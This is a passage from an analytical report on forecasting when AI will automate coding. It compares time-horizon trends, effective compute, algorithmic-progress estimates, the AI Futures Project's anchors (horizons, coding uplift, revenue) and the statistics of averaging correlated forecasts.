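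gA = gY/γ − gC

With METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute figures, this gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. Using that value of A to project the horizon simply reproduces the horizon trend. If METR's trend gets steeper while compute growth and γ stay the same, all the extra speed appears in the formula as algorithmic progress. If horizons double every four months and compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives algorithmic progress of about 20× a year.

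Effective compute is still useful for exploring what happens if its components grow at different rates. But if the forecaster used time horizons to estimate A, a date on this scale is not an independent check on the time-horizon date.

### Rival estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the most cited estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year. It measures capability by how well a model predicts text and covers models from 2012 to 2023. It includes only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and omits the later training that produces reasoning models. The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate in its data because both improved together. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, reports Whitfill's criticism that the true rate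 could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues used their benchmark-based capability score to estimate algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. They estimated how much capability rises with compute within three Llama families, then attributed the rest of the rise in the best models' scores to algorithms. The central estimates were fivefold a year using the original Llama family, fourfold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. Capability seemed to rise less with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so they attributed more of the overall improvement to algorithms. They could not find a reason for this difference.

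The highest estimates come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). For a series of capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each level and measured how quickly it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, with rates for individual levels ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold.

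A reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim. But both people still saw reasons for caution, because newer developers may train for the benchmarks and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. Scher's own forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

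Scher says he measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A developer catching up can use the leading model to produce training data. DistilBERT, for instance, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Forecasting when the best AI system will reach a new milestone requires the rate of improvement at the frontier, which could be slower.

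Forecasters can easily lose these differences when they reuse the numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives a single range of 3 to 60 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's personal best guess for software progress alone, including later training, which is also about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

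The effect on a date depends on how the forecaster converts compute to horizons. The estimate of A cancels out if the conversion comes from the past horizon trend, as it did for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but not if it comes from the open model families. With the families' slope, the 5.75 doublings to the 167-hour milestone require 3.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The table assumes that compute grows fivefold a year, except in the last column, where growth slows to 2.2-fold a year from May 2026 (half as many orders of magnitude a year) while algorithms keep improving at the old rate.

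| Algorithmic progress a year | Horizon doubling time it implies | Date at past compute growth | Date if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.8 months | August 2029 | December 2030 |
| 6-fold | 5.4 months | December 2028 | September 2029 |
| 16-fold | 4.2 months | May 2028 | October 2028 |
| 60-fold | 3.2 months | November 2027 | February 2028 |

The lowest estimate fits the horizon trend since 2019, and 16-fold fits most recent estimates of the doubling time, which are about four months. So if the Llama and Qwen slope still holds, something other than training compute has lately contributed far more than threefold a year. These matches don't confirm Scher's figure for the frontier.

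Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the delay from a compute slowdown, but only if algorithms can improve without more compute. In the 16-fold case, halving compute growth delays the milestone by five months. If algorithmic progress halved too, as Whitfill and colleagues' theory predicts, the delay would be two years.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace where past efficiency gains came from. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without certain improvements and measured how much each one reduced the compute needed. Most reduced it by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9,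 whereas multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7.

They then compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the compute the older LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale. When extended to the compute budgets of 2023, their measurements, combined with estimates from other papers, account for a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency. The move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale, make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

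This undermines the idea of a single multiplier A. Suppose developers train the same kind of transformer every year with more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their algorithms would seem to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. There would be no improvement relative to a standard transformer. Apparent algorithmic progress is therefore partly due to growth in compute, and it would slow if compute growth slowed.

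The reference method used for A also has to match the one used for the conversion. The Llama and Qwen slope comes from transformers, so it already includes transformers' gains from scale. A forecaster who combines it with a figure for A in which the same gains are attributed to algorithms counts them twice and gets too early a date. This risk of double counting is a reason to distrust even the table's threefold row as a forecast.

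The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the results depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning. The essay suggests that data may explain much of the recent progress, because capabilities rose over a year in which training compute grew little. If so, the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012–2023 may be weaker now, and a compute slowdown would slow progress less.

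### Whether AI research could offset a slowdown

AI systems could also make up for slower compute growth by doing more of the research themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses Whitfill and colleagues' work to attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to software. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a similar share for their capability score, which rises about 0.55 units a year, including 0.3 from algorithms. If software's share is 46%, software progress would have to become about 1.6 times as fast to offset a halving of compute growth, and 2.2 times as fast to offset a complete stop.

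Neither requires progress to keep accelerating, a harder condition that Tadepalli studies. He asks whether AI progress could speed itself up with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In his model, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human tasks don't hold up progress. The computing power needed to run each AI researcher must also fall quickly enough that the same computers can support a growing number of them.

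Each condition has a rate of return, and progress accelerates only if both exceed 1. For cheaper AI, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by that of research staff (0.86), which gives a return of 1.07. For the spread of automation, he uses METR's horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's suite to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The return for this condition is 3.45. He then ran 200,000 simulations, varying all the inputs within plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

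Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' main model. Neither model can therefore show how much AI researchers would help if experiments were scarce. Whitfill and colleagues include both inputs in an equation in their appendix. Under that equation, if compute had been growing about as fast as horizons and its growth then halved, research labour would have to grow at least fivefold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to compensate. Copies of AI systems could conceivably multiply that fast, but the equation assumes that labour can still replace experiments just as easily at that scale.

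*The least understood driver of AI progress* tentatively argues against a runaway acceleration but leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Some earlier analyses assumed threefold software progress a year, and its estimate of tenfold would make an acceleration look more likely. But those analyses also credited researchers with gains that came from training at larger scale. Better practice tasks for reinforcement learning might get around a shortage of training compute, since developers may be able to improve the tasks without using much more of it.

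The timing of the slowdown also matters because it affects how capable the AI systems available to help will be by then. If horizons double every four months until compute growth slows in January 2028, those systems will complete 99-hour tasks at 80% reliability. If horizons double every 196 days, they will complete 27-hour tasks at the same reliability.

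## Forecasting models that anchor one milestone on several measures

Forecasters who use a compute projection to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive have to estimate how much effective compute it needs. They base that estimate on another quantity, which they call an anchor. Some have tried several anchors for one milestone, so their work shows how much the dates change when the forecasters and the milestone stay the same.

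### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, defining it as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates of the compute required on biology and gave each estimate a weight.

Three of Cotra's six anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the human brain. They differ in effective horizon length, her term for how much experience, in subjective seconds, a system needs to tell whether a change to it helped. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* uses the idea to explain why AI systems handle short tasks better than long ones. A model that predicts the next word gets immediate feedback, but an AI can't practise founding a company a billion times a day. A longer horizon requires more training data and therefore more compute. Cotra put 20% on a short horizon, 30% on a medium one and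 15% on a long one. She put 10% on an anchor based on the size of the human genome, 5% on the computation a person's brain does while growing up, and 10% on the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were wrong. Her median date was 2050.

All six anchors are thresholds on a single scale, effective compute. Cotra made one projection of effective compute and estimated when it would cross each threshold, so the weights she gave the anchors reflect her uncertainty about the threshold, not about which scale to use.

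Later models kept her approach and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson's inputs assumed, and updating them moves the model's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034.

The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. It cites Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But the only forecast on its list that has come due is Hans Moravec's. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

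### The two methods behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Such an AI would match the output of an AI company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.

The first method extended METR's time-horizon trend to a threshold, allowing for AI speeding up research and for the trend changing shape. The forecasters gave ranges for each input. One of them centred the required horizon on about six weeks of work, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. That interval covers eight doublings, or more than four and a half years at the seven-month doubling time METR reported then. The interval from Eli Lifland, the project's own forecaster, reached 1,200 years, because he doubted that METR's tasks resemble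 real work and thought an AI might need a 1,200-year horizon on them to manage a few months of real work.

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. It then added time for the ways a real job differs from those problems, such as having larger codebases and less feedback.

With median inputs, the first method gave January 2027 if successive doublings got easier and September 2028 if the trend was a plain exponential. The second method gave December 2028. Changing the shape of the trend in the first method moved the date by 20 months, while switching from its exponential version to the second method moved it by three months.

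The forecasters also disagreed with one another. In the fuller analysis, Lifland's median was December 2028, while Nikola, a METR staff member, had a median of October 2027, and three forecasters at the company FutureSearch averaged January 2032. The title *AI 2027* came from the most likely single year, which is earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's own median for an intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028 by publication, and that other members of the team had later medians.

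Even then, the AI Futures Project noticed that other methods it tried also peaked in 2027, as did METR's simple extrapolation of the 2024–2025 trend to a one-month horizon. It called the match with METR "kind of a coincidence", because it had set a higher threshold than METR and assumed faster growth, and the two differences happened to cancel out.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared events with the scenario and judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of its pace. A forecaster can turn that into a date by stretching the scenario's schedule. The scenario places automated coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after its publication. At 75% of that pace, reaching it would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. At 60%, the date would be early 2028. The percentage depends on which measures go into it. The estimated effect of AI on research speed is much further behind schedule than the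 other measures, partly because the project has since lowered its estimate of how large that effect was at the start.

In December 2025, the project replaced its first method with a new model. With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years after the old date of January 2027. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. New estimates of the inputs, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experimental compute each added about a year. When the old model gave Lifland December 2028, he distrusted it enough to hold a personal median of 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to right.

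### From a horizon threshold to a date

The December 2025 model gets from a horizon threshold to a date in four steps:

1. The modellers simulate how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research without AI. This gives every past release date a value of effective compute, so METR's graph of horizon against date becomes a graph of horizon against effective compute.
2. They extend that curve until it reaches the chosen horizon threshold. The effective compute at that point is the Automated Coder's requirement, with an optional extra margin.
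3. They draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It has to match the help AI gives today and reach 100% at the requirement.
4. They run the model forward. Automated coding speeds up experiments, experiments improve algorithms, and better algorithms raise effective compute until it meets the requirement.

A higher threshold makes the date later in two ways. It puts the requirement further away, and it flattens the S-shaped curve, so AI provides less help along the way.

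The first step contained an error that grew with time. If AI is already speeding up research, effective compute has risen faster than in the human-only simulation, and each past doubling of the horizon took more effective compute than the simulation implies. The model's requirement was therefore too low and its date too early. The August 2026 version corrects this.

In December, Lifland's median threshold was a time horizon of about 125 years and Kokotajlo's was three years, both at 80% reliability. A commenter called both far higher than needed to automate enough coding that experiments become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125-year figure. Another reader defended high thresholds because METR's self-contained tasks do not test tacit knowledge, the unwritten understanding of a project.

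In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The threshold is partly a judgement about how METR's scale relates to real work, so new evidence about that relation can move the date even if the trend doesn't change.

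### Whether doublings get easier

One input, the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets how the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon compares with that needed for the previous one. If the factor is 1, every doubling takes the same amount, and if it is 0.9, each takes 10% less than the one before.

One argument for a value below 1 is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. Another is that going from one-second to one-day tasks probably takes many more new abilities than going from one-year to 100,000-year tasks, even though both lengthen the tasks by about the same factor. Kokotajlo accepts the theory but was reluctant to count the faster growth since 2024 as evidence for it. Other benchmarks sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow this way, and he thought a temporary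 boost from reinforcement learning was a more likely cause.

The table below shows the effect on the date for several thresholds, starting from the 3.1-hour horizon of May 2026, with a first doubling that takes four months and steady growth in effective compute. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Horizon threshold | Doublings | Date at a factor of 1 | Date at a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.75 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
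| 1 year | 9.3 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| 3 years | 10.9 | January 2030 | August 2028 |
| 125 years | 16.3 | October 2031 | February 2029 |

Even an infinite horizon is reached by September 2029 at a factor of 0.9, so people who disagree widely about the threshold can still expect similar dates. At a factor of 1, Kokotajlo's later threshold and Lifland's December threshold are reached 28 months apart.

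The full model spreads the dates further because it also includes a slowdown in the growth of compute and staff. One user of the project's website set the factor to 1, making the horizon exponential in effective compute, and reported that the Automated Coder moved to 2042. The user didn't give the earlier date, but *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), lists the December version's representative date as May 2031, which would make the delay about eleven years. That version of the website used Lifland's inputs. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the website had switched to Kokotajlo's by late January. The 2042 date fits Lifland's inputs, since one of the modellers got January 2040 with a factor of 0.99. Kokotajlo's inputs gave dates too early to match: 2034 for a pure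 exponential, five years later than his usual result, and 2030 if he also assumed the faster doubling time of about four months.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, gives a range of 2028 to 2049 for this factor alone. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine the factor precisely, since it's unclear what a horizon of several years means.

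A reader of the December post questioned whether the factor should affect the date. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a certain level of ability, and a straight trend would put the horizon at ten years when AI gets there. If the trend turns out to bend upwards and reach ten years much sooner, the Automated Coder could come sooner too. But ten years on METR's scale could instead represent less ability than people thought, in which case the date should stay the same and the threshold should rise. The arguments about infinite horizons and transferable skills are about how METR's scale relates to ability, not how fast ability grows. One of the modellers replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence of an Automated Coder. That defence is fair if the forecaster has good reason to trust the threshold, but thresholds as different as one, three and 125 years give little sign of that.

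### Anchoring on coding uplift

The August 2026 version keeps the time horizon and adds two more anchors. Its authors prefer one of the new anchors, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo had wanted a trend for this measure in December but had no data.

An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model tracks the extra speed, uplift minus 1, and assumes that this grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at the milestone and d the doubling time, the wait is

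d × log2((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028 if the count starts in mid-August 2026.

The threshold now matters much less. The full model implies an uplift of 32 at the milestone. Kokotajlo chose 20 because the model leaves out people's ability to use AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than they do. Using 32 would delay the date by only three and a half months.

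Today's uplift is far less certain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks those figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Responses to an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all AI research labour, and the uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027, 1.2 gives May 2029 and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

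The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run capability trend, so the forecasters recalculated using the later release date that the trend implied and got about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

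He notes that employees probably exaggerate the benefit, but that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration were increasing. The 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. A change in who answered, or in how the answers were averaged, could therefore account for some of the rise.

### Whether uplift can show that people are unnecessary

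A reader of the August update objected that no speed-up of human coders, however large, proves that AI can work without them. In Kwa's model, if AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). An AI that does 95% of the work therefore makes a team 20 times as fast, but without the people, the other 5% never gets done and the company has no finished software.

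The AI Futures Model avoids this by assumption. Its curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do levels off slightly above 100%, so AI passes 95% and eventually reaches 100%. Its authors think it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever. That seems reasonable in the long run, but the time from 95% to 100% then depends on the curve's shape, and no uplift survey has yet covered that range.

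Kwa assumes the opposite. In his model, AI never does all the work of AI research and development, and he forecasts when it will do 99%, which corresponds to an uplift of 100. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, an uplift of 100 would come in May 2029, a year after an uplift of 20. Kwa's own median is 2032, for a milestone that covers research as well as coding.

His model has eight inputs instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. It connects effective compute E directly to the automated share:

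f = σ(v(log E − log E_half))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's horizon curve, E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. Under Kwa's range for v, effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI to go from half the tasks to 73%, and by between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude to go from half to 99%. He assumes that algorithms currently improve fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, going from half to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, although automation would speed it up.

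So a forecast that drops the time horizon still needs a conversion curve. Kwa says the two main uncertainties in his forecast are how effective compute relates to automation and how to measure algorithmic progress. He still expects direct estimates of uplift to narrow the range of dates considerably. One of the AI Futures authors doubted that they would narrow it much until better data arrived.

### Anchoring on revenue

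The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters fit an exponential curve relating revenue to the ECI, extend it, and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Because the curve tracks revenue against the ECI instead of calendar time, the forecast can change if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research.

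Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect growth to slow and use a median of five to seven times a year. If the ECI keeps gaining 15 points a year, each tenfold increase in revenue would then correspond to 18 to 21 points instead of 15. The forecasters deliberately change the conversion rate because revenue depends on things besides ability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

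The project used revenue more crudely in December. It started from $20 billion a year and assumed 4.1-fold annual growth until revenue reached $100 trillion, around the end of 2031. A reader argued that revenue was the better measure for AGI because it is harder to game and has an obvious threshold, the size of the world economy. The Automated Coder has no such threshold, because a company could build one before many customers had bought it, or earn enormous sums from AI that still needs human engineers. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, setting the threshold ten times too high delays the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

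The next table compares the inputs by changing one at a time. The horizon rows cover the gap between Kokotajlo's April threshold and Lifland's December one. The tenfold range for revenue is only an illustration.

| Input | Range | Movement in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon threshold, equal doublings | 1 to 125 years | 28 months |
| Horizon threshold, each doubling 10% easier | 1 to 125 years | 8 months |
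| Revenue threshold | Tenfold | 14 to 17 months |
| Uplift threshold | 20 to 32 | 3.5 months |
| Present uplift | 1.2 to 4 | 20 months |
| Uplift doubling time | 3.5 to 5 months | 6 months |

Uplift has the best-defined threshold, but much of the uncertainty is in its present value, whereas METR can measure the present value of time horizons fairly well. Better studies could determine how much AI helps engineers today, but not what counts as a 125-year task. This is a good reason to prefer uplift even though the current data on it are poor.

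### How the model connects the anchors

Each of the three anchors gives a required level of effective compute. For horizons and revenue, the forecasters choose a threshold and convert it to effective compute. For uplift, they enter today's uplift and its growth rate, which determine the shape of the automation curve, and the model calculates where that curve reaches full automation. The 32-fold uplift at the milestone is therefore an output of the full model, not an input.

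The website now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute. The model treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute:

ECI = 161 + 15 × (log E − log E_now)/g

E_now is today's effective compute, and g is the current yearly increase in log E. The two fixed points are the index value and growth rate in August 2026. Each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, so the two measures always give the same date in this model.

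The straight line is a modelling choice, and past data test it only weakly. The project's estimates imply that effective compute grew by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, 15 points a year is 8.8 points per order of magnitude, so the four orders between those models should have added 35 points. Epoch AI's central estimates are only 24 points apart. However, effective compute may be growing faster now, which would reduce the points per order, and Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 is just wide enough to allow a 35-point gap.

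### The agreement between the three dates

Each author weights the three anchors, and the model combines the resulting forecasts in a mixture. Uplift gets the most weight, because its threshold is clearer and because uplift minus 1 seems closer to exponential in log effective compute than the time horizon does. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

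Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him "basically the same answer". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates, so he took the match as some reason to be more confident. Because the *AI 2027* comparison gave a date of mid-2027, he moved his forecast to one month earlier than the model's.

The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that its authors may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

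The match also depends on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. In the simplified calculations above, Kokotajlo's uplift inputs lead to May 2028. His one-year horizon threshold leads to June 2028 if each doubling is 10% easier than the last, but to June 2029 if all doublings are equally hard. How much weight the agreement deserves depends on how independent the guesses were.

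The other two authors made larger adjustments. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a delay caused by a pause in training or a government limit would not make them wrong.

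### The November revision

The AI Futures Project (2026) revised its August forecasts on 10 November in "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", following METR's report on AI research inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the project, which implies that the project puts it above 50%. A superhuman AI researcher would do all AI research without people, so the Automated Coder would have to arrive by then too. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was 2031.

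Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks many forecasters were correcting for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress. He asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability graph. He also warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

### Asking experts for a date

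Experts can also name a year without using a capability scale, but they still have to decide what counts as the milestone. The December post cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 when it was defined as machines outperforming people at every possible task without help, and 2116 under another definition. Those medians are 69 years apart, far more than the gap between any of the AI Futures Project's own anchors. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year it would reach a given probability. The project concluded that most experts had not thought much about forecasting AGI and that there was nothing close to a consensus.

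## Whether dates from different scales should be averaged

The central estimates for the 167-hour milestone were April 2028 from time horizons, April or May 2028 from the ECI, and September 2028 from effective compute. The average of these dates is early June 2028.

The usual argument for averaging is that errors partly cancel. Suppose AI reaches a milestone in four years, and two forecasters had predicted three years and six. One was a year too early and the other two years too late, but their average of 4.5 years is only six months too late. If they had predicted six and seven years, nothing would cancel, and the average would be 2.5 years too late. Even then, averaging does no worse than picking one of the forecasts at random would on average, because the averaged forecast's error never exceeds the mean error of the individual forecasts.

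Averaging forecasts has a good track record. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research that took off with a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. It begins with Francis Galton, who in 1906 collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that their average was remarkably close. In a 1982 forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, a simple average beat the individual methods. In 1989 Robert Clemen described the evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy as "virtually unanimous" (quoted in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*).

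But Wang and colleagues add that combining forecasts is unlikely to help if they use similar methods and largely the same information. Dates from different capability scales may well have that problem.

### How much three forecasts are worth

Suppose n forecasts are equally good and right on average, and the error of each has variance σ². (Here σ is the typical size of an error, not the logistic function.) Let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasts' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average's error is then

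σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With ρ = 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, so averaging three forecasts cuts the variance to a third. With ρ = 0.8, it is 2.6σ²/3, or 87% of the variance of a single forecast. The number of independent forecasts that would give the same variance is n divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which here is 3/2.6, or about 1.15.

| Correlation between errors | What three forecasts are worth | Fall in the typical error | What any number of forecasts is worth, at most |
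|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 42% | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 18% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 7% | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 2% | 1.05 |

The conversion to independent forecasts comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985). Their *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* found the upper bounds "remarkably low", because the variance falls towards ρσ² and no further as n grows. As the last column shows, even a thousand forecasts are worth only 1.25 independent ones at a correlation of 0.8. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call the result surprising and try to explain it intuitively.

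A correlation of 0.8 is realistic in at least one field. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States that goes back to 1968. They found that the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 13 to 16%, and averaging fifteen reduced it by only 15 to 18%. For inflation, where forecasters disagreed more, averaging five forecasts reduced it by 28 to 34%.

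Diebold and colleagues also show how equal correlations can arise. Each forecaster's error could be the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. If the shared part is typically two years and the individual part one year, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Averaging reduces only the individual part. It also doesn't remove any common bias, so if every scale makes AI look a year closer to the milestone than it is, the average date will be a year too early.

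The formula assumes the forecasts are equally good. If one forecast has a typical error of 1 year, another has a typical error of 1.5 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their simple average has a typical error of 1.19 years, which is worse than the better forecast alone. If the errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of 0.9 years, which is better than either forecast. High correlation therefore makes it riskier to include a weak forecast for variety.

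### Why forecasters who use different evidence still agree

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's estimate as a weighted combination of several pieces of evidence, or cues, plus random error. In this model, the correlation between the cues is central to how strongly the experts' estimates correlate.

If two experts use the same two cues, but one gives the first cue two-thirds of the weight and the other gives it one-third, their estimates will correlate at 0.8 without random error. This holds even if the cues are unrelated, because both experts use both cues. If the cues correlate at 0.9, the estimates correlate at 0.99. The ECI and time horizons have risen together, so two people could disagree strongly about which to trust and still make nearly the same forecast.

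Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between experts in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. These are correlations between the experts' estimates, but the variance formula requires ρ, the correlation between their errors. Two excellent forecasters will give similar estimates because both are close to the truth, so the cited figures can't be used directly as ρ. The close correlation between the ECI and time horizons can't be either. Calculating ρ requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, and no AI milestone of this size has an outcome yet.

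The likely value is still high, because the forecasts share so much:

- The scales rank largely the same frontier models, so an unusually strong release raises all of them.
- METR's tasks set the horizon threshold, and the ECI and compute dates both borrow it.
- The conversion rates come from the same few models, and the compute forecasts draw on the same Epoch AI figures.
- Some of the same people choose the inputs on every scale.

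In Costa's audit, the 71 quantitative results came from the equivalent of 1.85 equally represented sources.

The June 2028 average mostly counts one forecast three times, because the ECI and compute dates both relied on time horizons.

The errors in the forecasts are plausibly less correlated when forecasters choose a separate threshold on each scale, as the AI Futures Project does. Thresholds are among the least certain inputs, and someone who sets the horizon threshold too high won't necessarily do the same for coding uplift. If the shared error and the error specific to each forecast are each typically one year, the correlation is 0.5, and three forecasts are as informative as 1.5 independent ones. Averaging them is then useful, since it makes the typical error about 18% smaller than a single forecast's.

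### The agreement between the AI Futures anchors

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident after time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. The AI Futures Project combined these anchors in a mixture, but a mixture of three identical forecasts has the same spread as each of them. Any extra confidence has to come from treating the anchors as separate evidence, as Kokotajlo did when he adjusted the result.

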